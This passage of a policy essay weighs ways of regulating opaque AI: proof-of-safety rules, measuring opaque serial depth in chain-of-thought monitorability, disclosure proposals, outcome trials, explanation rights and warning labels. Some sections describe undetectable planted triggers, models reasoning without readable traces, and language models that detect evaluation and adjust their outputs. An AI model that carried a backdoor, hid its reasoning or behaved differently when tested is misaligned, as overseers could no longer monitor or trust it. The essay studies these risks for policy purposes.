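Such a ban would do more harm now than it would have then. As the Italian cases illustrate, people now rely on chatbots that no regulator approved in advance, and a law that removed them would hurt those users. Malgieri and Pasquale mention that older applications could be exempted, which would spare the users but leave in place many of the systems that made people want the law.

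A regulator could instead tolerate a low rate of false accusations, much as drug regulators tolerate side effects. This is more realistic, but it no longer requires proof. The developer would then need good measurements, and the remaining dispute would be over whether tests can replace understanding.

Proof also requires an exact statement of what to prove, which is much easier to write for some items on Russell's list than for others. A developer might be able to prove, without understanding the model, that it can't copy itself to another computer, because ordinary software around the model controls what it can reach. But whether a sentence defames someone depends on facts about that person outside the program. Taken literally, the rule is workable for a few behaviours and amounts to a ban for the rest.

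Even a regulator with full access to a system might miss a hidden trigger. According to Russell, a company that trains a network for someone else can plant a trigger that makes it produce any output the company wants, and nobody can detect it. An inspector would therefore need evidence about how the developer trained the system, as well as access to the finished product. Russell hopes researchers will eventually build AI in ways that allow formal proofs, but he notes that the field of proving software correct overlaps little with current AI research.

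### What if developers elsewhere carry on?

If only one country enforced such a rule, the same systems might still arrive from abroad. Russell replies that every state wants AI to remain under human control, so an agreement should be possible, as it was for nuclear safety and for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, while governments that gave up language models would have no close substitute, and each would have reason to suspect the others of cheating.

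An agreement between states would not stop criminals or people who download free models. Russell considers it essentially impossible to police the spread of software, so he proposes controlling hardware instead. Very few companies can make advanced chips, and their factories cost tens of billions of dollars. Governments might require computers to check each program before running it. At first, computers would check for the digital signature of an authorised producer, as many web browsers already do. Later, each program could come with a proof of safety, which is far easier for a computer to check than for anyone to find.

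Russell calls the switch a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users. A signature shows only who made a program, and a proof of safety again requires deciding exactly what to prove. Older machines without the check would still run any program. The plan might make an international agreement easier to enforce, but it could hardly replace one.

### Restricting models that reason without readable text

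A narrower proposal exempts today's language models and targets designs that would make them harder to read. In 2023 Russell pointed out that a language model couldn't deliberate for long, because it passed its input through a fixed number of layers and then had to produce output. Written reasoning gets around this limit by letting the model write down an intermediate result and take it back in as input. Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) compares this to a person jotting down working in a hard sum.

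When a model reasons in words, people can read its reasoning, although the text may not be faithful to what produced the answer. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in which the model feeds its internal numbers back into itself without turning them into words. It could then reason at length without leaving a readable trace. Unusually, the reason for restricting such a model is its opacity itself, so the objection applies even if nobody has seen one do harm.

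In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind offer a way to measure the difference. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computing steps, each depending on the one before, that a model can carry out between one readable point and the next. To estimate it, they break the model into simple operations on at most two numbers each and count operations that can happen at the same time as one step.

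The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the results (two steps, because it can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). The output needs one step to multiply and two to add. The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

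For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, which has 27 billion learned numbers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a depth of at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps, because each new token is a readable point and the count starts again. The design of a model matters much more, as the table shows. L is the number of layers, D the quantity of numbers the model holds for each token, and K the number of reasoning steps it takes without readable text.

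| Design | Opaque serial depth grows roughly in line with |
|---|---|
| Standard language model with written reasoning | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which carries internal numbers from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Model that feeds its internal numbers back in as reasoning | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between conversations | no fixed limit |

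Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic calculator to get a depth of 4,096 for a test design with 91 billion learned numbers and 11,268 for a Gemma model with 12 billion. If the largest Gemma model took 1,000 reasoning steps in internal numbers, the bound on its depth would rise from under 12,000 to nearly 12 million, and a rule based on size wouldn't catch the change.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that they have no precise definition. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a fixed standard in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if its developer hasn't since added new kinds of output or changed what the outputs stand for. A regulator could apply this test to a design before training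 begins, earlier than Russell's or Malgieri and Pasquale's checks. Sheffield and colleagues find that opaque serial depth has grown slowly in models with public weights, but reasoning in internal numbers could raise it sharply.

Sheffield and colleagues' standard is easier to enforce because it ignores most of what happens later in training, so a model whose written reasoning had turned into gibberish could still have a low depth score. They accept this and want companies to report depth alongside direct tests of readability. Depth also has little to do with the black boxes Rudin would ban. A small network that refused loans for reasons nobody could follow would score very low, since it wouldn't need a long chain of steps.

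Some designs are more worrying than others. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts many tokens at once and then revises them, and concludes that it keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning. Later models of this kind might be less transparent, especially after heavy training that rewards only correct results.

### Disclosure first

The issue became public in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that this, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra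 appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which recommended that developers report this kind of information.

A factor of two would be reassuring, since the designs that critics fear could multiply depth by thousands, but the public had no independent confirmation of the company's figure. Within days, *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), from the safety research group Redwood Research, called for figures that outsiders have verified. Redwood wants them to cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. The checkers could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, and wouldn't have to see the design. Companies would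 also publish a policy on how much readability they would give up for performance, but the proposal wouldn't forbid them to build an unreadable model.

Industry norms are looser. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers run standard tests of readability, once these exist, and report the results "as appropriate". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for companies to publish, two on the quality of the written reasoning and two on how much it helps overseers. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

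Delaney, Guest and Araujo (2025), in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why voluntary restraint might not last. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept readable designs, but a company that did so alone could lose to rivals with cheaper systems. They define the "monitorability tax" as the cost of keeping designs readable relative to the benefit to society. If the tax is low, promises between companies may be enough. A higher tax would call for domestic law or, if the competition is international, a treaty.

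Nobody can know how much developers give up by keeping a model's reasoning readable until someone builds a competitive model without readable reasoning, and by then that company will have a strong reason to keep using it. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways of verifying compliance now, and researchers to work on controlling unreadable models in case the effort fails. A temporary agreement also carries some risk, because if it collapsed after a few years, companies might all rush into designs that hardly anyone had studied.

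### A lawsuit and a proposal from OpenAI

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, so it is based on danger rather than opacity. Russell would put the burden of proof on developers, but in a lawsuit it normally falls on the plaintiffs. The leaders' warnings may help the plaintiffs, but they don't by themselves make a business practice unlawful.

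On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Like Russell's rule, the proposal would require developers to provide evidence before going further. But Russell wants regulators to judge the evidence, while this proposal would have companies agree on the limits, and "adequate" is as hard to define as "safe".

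A model that nobody understood could pass every limit if its safeguards were good enough, so opacity isn't the reason for restricting models here either. The suggested metric, from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Perplexity gives an idea of a model's ability but not of how it works.

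Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that models' written reasoning may become harder to interpret if companies greatly expand reinforcement learning on difficult problems. So if Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity could make models more opaque.

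## The case for judging systems by tested results

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people on Twitter to imagine they had cancer and could choose between two surgeons. One was a black-box AI that couldn't explain how it worked but cured 90 per cent of its patients. The other was a human who cured 80 per cent. Hinton asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

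Out of 1,000 patients, the machine surgeon would cure 900 and the human surgeon 800, so a ban would mean 100 fewer cures. AI Now's recommendation would keep the machine out of public hospitals, and the House of Lords committee's would keep it out of private ones too. People who would judge systems by results think 100 cures are far too many to lose for the sake of an explanation. They would ask for a trial instead. With about 200 patients for each surgeon, a trial would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap this large.

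### Treatments that nobody could explain

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for this view in 2019. He disagrees with critics of black boxes who expect medical experts to justify their advice as a structural engineer would, by working out from loads and materials why a bridge needs a certain beam. Engineers can do this, London says, because they know almost everything relevant about what makes a bridge stand or fall. Doctors know much less about the body. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although it is still uncertain why it works.

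Doctors have also trusted plausible explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. Researchers who gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer stopped their trial early because these people developed more cancer, and died more often, than the comparison group. About half the drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail there, even though their developers presumably had good reasons to expect success.

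London concludes that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing matters more than explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless its supporters can show that patients gain enough to make up for the lost accuracy. But he would require more than a good score before a hospital could use a system. Regulators would approve each system for particular tasks, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would have to test it on data from varied places, look for situations where it fails, and compare it with existing care in a trial that measured outcomes patients care about. Audits would continue after approval.

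London can therefore read the pneumonia case differently. The neural network predicted who would die under the usual care, and it was right that patients with asthma rarely did. Using its predictions to decide who needed care would have been a mistake, but a licence only for predicting deaths under the usual care would have prevented it. This is a good reply, but somebody still has to notice that the two tasks differ, and in this case the clue came from a more readable program.

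The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a black-box problem. In *Against Interpretability*, summarised by Pedeferri (2021), she argues that words like "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. She adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to another goal, such as preventing discrimination, which they may be able to pursue directly. An auditor who suspects a lender of treating women unfairly can resubmit old applications with only the sex changed and see whether the decisions change. The auditor can also compare refusal rates for men and women with similar finances, in case the system is inferring sex from other facts.

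Krishnan's second argument is stronger than her first. Even without a precise definition, people can see that a short points table is easier to follow than a network with a billion weights. But she is right about discrimination, and the auditor's tests may well be more informative than inspecting the weights. Those tests depend on the auditor suspecting the right thing, such as the snow in the case of the classifier that mistook huskies in snow for wolves.

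Other critics of traceability would require reasons for some decisions and not for others. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing. One of his examples is a program that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognises the signs with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins thinks it would be absurd to switch the program off because no one can explain how it identifies them.

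The program could cause harm if operators came to assume that nobody's heart has stopped unless it raises the alarm. He mentions this worry in a footnote, yet he also says that the program can't cause harm, because a cardiac arrest it missed would have gone unrecognised without it anyway. A trial that compared operators with and without the program could reveal this effect, which measuring its accuracy alone never would. That is a good reason to insist on London's kind of test.

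### Are people any easier to follow?

A patient who rejects an AI surgeon gets a human surgeon whose judgement is also partly hidden. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard people don't meet. A loan officer may make up his mind in the first few seconds because the applicant is well dressed, and then sincerely give a more respectable reason. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search the precedents until one seems to support it. Appeals correct only some of these decisions, since higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest.

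The House of Lords committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as law, medicine and finance, even if that made the systems less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that the people who now make these decisions can't provide such transparency either. The researchers would set stricter standards where more is at stake. Parole decisions would need regular checks of their outcomes, whether a person or a machine makes them, while a program that recommends music might need only a certificate.

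They still support a right to an explanation, but want the kind people normally give each other, which mentions the main factors and leaves out the underlying mechanism. For example, a car insurer might tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates Zerilli and colleagues' case as two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, it is a mistake to want it to be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true. If loan officers hide prejudice behind respectable reasons, that is a reason to expect more of loan officers, and a bank replacing them has a chance to get something better. Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably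 be justified if AI became much more accurate and less biased than people. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend stricter standards for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

Scale is another possible reason to be stricter with machines than with people. An applicant who meets a prejudiced loan officer can try another branch, but if every branch uses the same network, it will probably refuse her everywhere. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that decisions with a larger impact should meet a higher standard, whether people or machines make them. This position is consistent, but it would still mean stricter rules for a widely used program than for the individual loan officers it replaces.

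Comparing a machine with people is most useful as a reminder not to judge the machine in isolation. When a regulator bans an opaque system, the decision usually goes back to a person, so the regulator should know how often that person is wrong.

### When good results don't carry over

Hinton's question assumes that the cure rates are the same everywhere. Suppose the machine earned its 90 per cent in hospitals like those that supplied its training data and cures only 70 per cent of patients elsewhere, while the human cures 80 per cent everywhere. If p is the share of patients in unfamiliar hospitals, the machine's overall cure rate is

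0.9 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p = 0.9 − 0.2p

This falls to the human's 0.8 when p is one half.

| Patients in unfamiliar hospitals | Machine's cures per 1,000 | Difference from the human |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | +100 |
| A quarter | 850 | +50 |
| Half | 800 | 0 |
| Three-quarters | 750 | −50 |

A ban would be a poor response to these figures. If half the patients are in unfamiliar hospitals, using the machine only in the familiar ones gives 450 + 400 = 850 cures, which is more than using either surgeon everywhere. But this requires knowing which hospitals are unfamiliar. Doctors often wait five years before they consider a cancer patient cured, so an unfamiliar hospital could operate on many people before its results looked bad.

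A model's score can fall sharply on new data. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care, using records of 68,546 stays between 2008 and 2019. The network's AUC was 0.954 on the training data but 0.760 on later patients. A simple model using measurements chosen by experts went from 0.733 to 0.739. Much of the network's drop may have come from memorising its training records, and the rest from changes in how hospitals treated patients and recorded their data.

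Lukas judges the simple model better because it was more stable. That is a strange reason, since the network was still slightly better on the later patients, the only ones a hospital could help. The real danger is that a hospital might buy the network because of its 0.954 score and use it for decisions that a score of 0.760 doesn't justify.

The problem is similar in other fields. On public loan records, the AUC of the most complex model Lukas tested fell by 0.039 as the economy changed, while that of a simple model rose by 0.020. In a comparison he describes as exploratory, he also looked at published results from 15 fields. Simple models did better in eight of the ten fields where conditions keep shifting, such as medicine and finance, and complex models did better in all five where the rules stay fixed, such as games.

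These results show a weakness in the analogy with drugs. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a network's output depends on scanners, record-keeping and local habits, which a hospital may change without considering the network. During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers built hundreds of tools to detect the disease, and reviewers judged most to be at high risk of bias. According to Lukas, such models had learned to rely on clues like the tags hospitals put on their images.

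In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity in medicine as a problem to the extent that it makes models less likely to work in new settings or worsens the decisions doctors make with them. Someone who understands how a model works may be able to predict where it will fail. A local trial gives better evidence, but that evidence comes later, and the trial puts the patients in it at risk.

### What a test can miss

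Even in the right hospital, a test can mislead if the surgeons treat different kinds of patients. Suppose that both of Hinton's surgeons cure 95 per cent of early cancers and 65 per cent of advanced ones. If half the human's patients have early cancer, the human's cure rate is 80 per cent. If five-sixths of the machine's patients do, its rate is 90 per cent. The difference would come entirely from the choice of patients, and banning the machine would not reduce the number of cures. Assigning patients to surgeons at random solves this problem, and London's insistence on proper trials partly guards against it.

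Sometimes a system passes because the test shares a quirk with the training data. Lukas mentions a complex model that beat simpler ones at predicting which psychiatric patients would return to hospital, even on records its developers had held back for testing. Researchers later found that it relied on when patients received medication, which correlated with nurses' shift changes. The model would have passed further tests on records from the same wards, but it might have failed if the nurses' shifts had changed.

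Some language models are harder to judge by testing because, as Rost reports, they can detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their outputs, which a drug in a trial cannot do. Repeating the same kind of test on such a model a thousand times may add very little evidence about how it behaves in ordinary use. Testers can make their tests more realistic or observe the model in ordinary use, but the second option exposes real people to whatever it does. This is much less of a concern for a program that only classifies photographs of skin.

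### What a refused applicant needs

Even a perfectly measured error rate describes only a group. If a lender refuses 1,000 people and good tests show that 5 per cent of its refusals are mistakes, 50 of those people should have had loans, but nobody can tell from the error rate which 50.

*The Right to Explanation*, by the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, centres on this kind of concern. She argues that people need "informed self-advocacy", the ability to tell decision-makers what matters to them, adjust their behaviour to the rules and challenge mistakes. In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model to identify poor teachers, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Under such a system, a good teacher can neither show that her score is wrong nor learn how to raise it.

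Another of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skilled jobs he was qualified for and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't know from a score alone that they had anything to complain about. Audits might eventually detect a pattern of discrimination, but she thinks the people affected also need to hear why the employer considers the test relevant.

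Her right would give people an outline of the rules and the reasons for them, with free expert help. It doesn't require anyone to trace every step of a calculation. She gives the example of an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when they had no income and properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could dispute their debts without knowing more about how the program had handled their own case.

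Vredenburgh would rule out some opaque systems. If a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or withholds something people are entitled to, they must have a chance to understand how to comply with the rules. If the decision distributes a benefit, such as one job among many, a rougher explanation may be enough. This objection probably wouldn't apply to Hinton's surgeon, because a patient who agrees to an operation isn't trying to satisfy the surgeon's rules or answer an accusation.

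*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases no such right exists. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract. But that difficulty could equally justify keeping opaque systems out of decisions that require reasons. Robbins takes this view and would not let machine learning decide on loans at all.

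Robbins also thinks that explanations would make machine learning pointless here. He argues that to judge whether the reasons for a refusal are acceptable, the bank must already know which considerations are acceptable, and it could then write them into an ordinary program. This overlooks how much each consideration should count. A bank may know that income and debt are fair grounds without knowing how many points to give each, and machine learning can find that out from past loans. Rudin's points tables work this way, so Robbins's argument is less of a problem for her than for someone who wants a black box with explanations attached.

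### Outputs that people can check

Sometimes a system's output can be checked directly, so nobody needs to understand the system or know its track record. In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The theorem means that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

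Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language, has verified the proof. It accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and results already established. How the model found the step does not matter, and the proof would be just as certain if the model had failed on 99 other problems. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the conjecture, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of a slightly different statement. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

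Rudin's ban has an exception for results that people can easily check, and *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins 2025) centres on the same distinction. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can order a biopsy, so how the program reached that result hardly matters. When a program picks the best candidate for a job, no comparable check exists, because even if the new employee does well, one of the rejected candidates might have done better.

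However, the mole case differs from the proof case because biopsies catch only the program's false alarms. If a program examines 1,000 moles, 50 of them cancerous, and flags 100, including 45 of the cancers, biopsies will clear the 55 false alarms. But if doctors rely on the program, nobody will biopsy the other 900 moles, and the five remaining cancers will go untreated. When a model fails to find a proof, mathematicians are no worse off. Robbins notes that the mole-classifying program he discusses performs poorly on dark skin. If it tends to miss cancers there, biopsies of the moles it flags won't reveal the problem.

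Banks and courts can't see the mistakes they make when they refuse loans or bail. A bank finds out whether the people it accepts repay, but not whether those it turned away would have. A judge who keeps someone in jail never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. A bank could measure its mistakes by lending to a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse. It would lose some money but get evidence that no study of past customers could provide. Courts could hardly release a random sample of defendants they considered dangerous. Neither experiment would let a particular applicant or defendant check the decision about them.

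High-stakes work is most like the proof when the system only proposes something and a reliable check comes before anyone can get hurt. For example, a new drug molecule that a model suggests would still have to go through laboratory tests and clinical trials. A lawyer can look up every case a chatbot cites before filing a brief, although that won't reveal a relevant case the chatbot left out. A laboratory can often confirm a suspected infection, but a doctor may have to start treatment before the result arrives.

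*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a convincing case against black boxes that act on their own in medicine, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. A doctor who can check a tool's suggestion has much less need to know how the tool reached it. Hinton's AI surgeon can't be checked in this way, because nobody can undo a cut or confirm beforehand that it will cure the patient. The case for letting the system operate therefore depends entirely on how well earlier patients did and how closely they resembled the next one.

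## The case for labels and notices instead of bans

A government could leave Hinton's AI surgeon legal and require hospitals to tell patients that nobody can explain how it works. Patients could then choose between a better chance of a cure with the machine and a human surgeon they could question.

### What supporters expect of a label

The main attraction of a label is that it leaves the choice to the user. Someone with months to live may accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse, and a regulator who bans the system decides for both of them.

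Supporters also expect labels to help buyers compare products while keeping useful ones on sale. A clinic choosing between two programs that read X-rays won't learn much from their advertisements. If both makers had to publish error rates measured on the same images, the clinic could pick the better program, and the maker of the worse one would have a reason to improve it. A company might also fix a fault to avoid an embarrassing label, which would help even people who never read labels.

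The argument from choice is weaker when the person who reads the label isn't the person at risk. A label on a credit-scoring program reaches the business that buys the scores. The woman in Austria didn't choose the program that found her not creditworthy, so a label on it wouldn't have prevented the refusal.

Labels also differ a great deal in what they say. For an app that checks photographs of moles for cancer, they might look like this:

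| Kind of label | Example |
|---|---|
| Identity notice | "A computer program assessed your photo." |
| General warning | "Results may be wrong." |
| Specific warning | "This app misses more cancers on dark skin." |
| Published fact sheet | A document that gives the app's purpose, the photos its makers used to train and test it, and its error rates for different groups |
| Danger label | "Unsafe." |

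AI developers usually call the fact sheet a model card. Identity notices and general warnings cost little to write because they are true of every such app and require no testing. A specific warning can be written only after someone has found the fault. A fact sheet also requires testing, and it will probably be more useful to a hospital's purchasing department than to a patient.

### What "unsafe" would claim

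Investigators who have found only that nobody can explain a system's outputs don't have enough evidence to call it unsafe. "Unsafe" implies that the system is likely to do unacceptable harm, and an opaque system can be harmless, as AlphaGo was.

"Not verified" means that nobody has shown the system to be safe, which is a weaker claim than "unsafe". It would still be false of an opaque diagnostic program that had passed good clinical trials. If the only concern is opacity, the accurate label is that nobody can explain the system's individual outputs. "Not verified" suits a system that hasn't been through independent tests, whether it is a neural network or a points table. The label should also name the use, since a program that has passed tests on adults' X-rays may be unverified for children's.

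In the United States the wording also matters legally, because the right to free speech limits what a government can make a company say. Courts are fairly lenient about compulsory statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and stricter about others. *NAWG, et al v. Rob Bonta, et al* (2023), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate. An international agency had called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic", but scientists had reached no consensus. The court found it misleading to say glyphosate was "known" to cause cancer. It also rejected a newer wording, because the overall message was still that glyphosate is unsafe. The dissenting judge objected that the majority had judged this message instead of checking whether the actual words were accurate.

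In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Rob Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked similar warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms in foods such as potatoes during frying, roasting or baking. The court distinguished a hazard, which can cause cancer under some circumstances, from a risk, which depends on how potent the chemical is and how much people consume. Several agencies had found that acrylamide was a hazard, mainly because it caused tumours in rats and mice. Studies of people had found no consistent link between cancer and the amounts in food, although a medical expert for the state doubted that such studies could settle the matter.

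An "unsafe" label based only on opacity would have less evidence to support it than the acrylamide warning, since nobody would have shown even a hazard. A company would find it much harder to object to a true statement that no independent body had tested its system.

### How much a label tells a buyer

Suppose a buyer can choose among 100 systems, ten of which are dangerous, and can't tell which ones. A regulator could label all 100. It could instead label only the 80 that are opaque, nine of which are dangerous, or only the 15 that have failed safety tests, eight of which are dangerous.

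| Systems with the label | Dangerous systems among them | Chance of danger with the label | Chance of danger without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 10 | 10% | (every system has it) |
| The 80 opaque systems | 9 | 11% | 5% (1 in 20) |
| The 15 that failed tests | 8 | 53% | 2% (2 in 85) |

Putting the label on every system doesn't help a buyer choose among them, because the buyer already knew that one in ten was dangerous. The opacity label raises the estimated risk of a labelled system only from 10 to 11 per cent, though a buyer who can manage with one of the 20 transparent systems can use it to halve the risk. But avoiding all the opaque systems means giving up 71 harmless ones, while avoiding those that failed tests means giving up only seven.

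The difference comes from how much more often dangerous systems get the label than harmless ones do:

odds of danger with the label = odds before × (share of dangerous systems labelled ÷ share of harmless systems labelled)

Before any label is applied, the odds that a system is dangerous are 1 to 9. The opacity label multiplies those odds by only 1.14, because it goes on 90 per cent of the dangerous systems and 79 per cent of the harmless ones. The test label multiplies them by about 10, because it goes on 80 per cent of the dangerous systems and about 8 per cent of the harmless ones.

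These invented tests are rather good. Real ones may miss more of the dangerous systems, and buyers would then be wrong to feel safe with an unlabelled one. Even so, by the same arithmetic, a line under every chatbot saying that it can make mistakes doesn't help anyone choose between them. Such a line could be useful only if it made people check the answers more often, and experiments would have to test whether it does.

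### Do people use what companies must disclose?

Even an informative label doesn't help people who ignore it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), two American law professors, argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that requiring disclosure generally fails. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their later book, Ben-Shahar (2014) writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". His examples include fine print and the long terms that people click past.

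Ben-Shahar and Schneider blame the failure of disclosure laws on the politics that produce them, the incentives of the companies that have to disclose, and people's limited ability to use the information. All three could easily affect AI labels. A legislature can require a notice without spending much or banning anything that voters like. A company can comply by publishing a 40-page model card that mentions a serious fault on page 31. A patient who finds that page may still not know what an error rate of 6 per cent means for her. In a 2015 essay, Ben-Shahar and Schneider urge policymakers to decide which problems need regulation, and then to assess which response would help.

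The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that the two professors overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. The washing instructions in a jumper are a plausible example, because they give one piece of advice to someone about to need it. A warning such as "This app misses more cancers on dark skin" is more like a washing instruction than like a page of terms and conditions.

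A fact sheet can also help people who never see it, because a hospital's purchasing staff, a journalist or a rival company might read about a fault on page 31 and make it known. The criticism of notices therefore applies mostly to those that depend on busy members of the public to read, understand and act on them.

### California's cancer warnings

California has required warnings on a large scale since voters approved Proposition 65 in 1986. The state keeps a list of about 900 chemicals that it considers causes of cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. Businesses must warn people before exposing them to a listed chemical, unless the exposure is low enough to be exempt. Failing to warn can cost a business up to $2,500 a day for each violation. Private individuals can sue, and if they win they can keep a quarter of the penalty and recover their lawyers' fees.

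A needless warning costs much less than a lawsuit, so businesses warn too often. This became even easier after 2016, when the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) adopted rules allowing a short warning that named no chemical. The agency intended it for small packages, but OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023) describes such warnings on washing machines, refrigerators and stoves. Between 2019 and early 2023, the agency sent 40 letters asking businesses about the exposures behind their warnings, and most of the businesses did not identify an exposure likely to need one. An office manager told one customer that nothing in the company's pet bed could cause cancer, but that the company had to put the warning on everything. A shop worker wrote that some customers were "numb to the warning labels and don't care at all".

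OEHHA's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2021) quotes an appliance manufacturer that admitted the average customer might never be exposed to the chemicals inside its machines. The manufacturer had added a warning "out of an abundance of caution", and a guitar maker gave the same reason for its own warning.

Over-warning could make even the best label in the invented example far less informative. Suppose that the makers of 45 of the 85 systems that didn't fail the tests also add the label for fear of being sued, and that one of these 45 is dangerous. The label is now on 60 systems, nine of them dangerous, and the chance that a labelled system is dangerous has fallen from 53 to 15 per cent.

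OEHHA has responded by making the short warning more specific. An amendment that took effect in January 2025 requires it to name at least one chemical, though National Law Review's *Proposition 65* notes that businesses have until 2028 to comply. The agency expects that when businesses have to name a chemical, some will discover they don't need to warn at all. A similar rule for AI would require a company to name a particular kind of error, so "can make mistakes" would no longer be enough.

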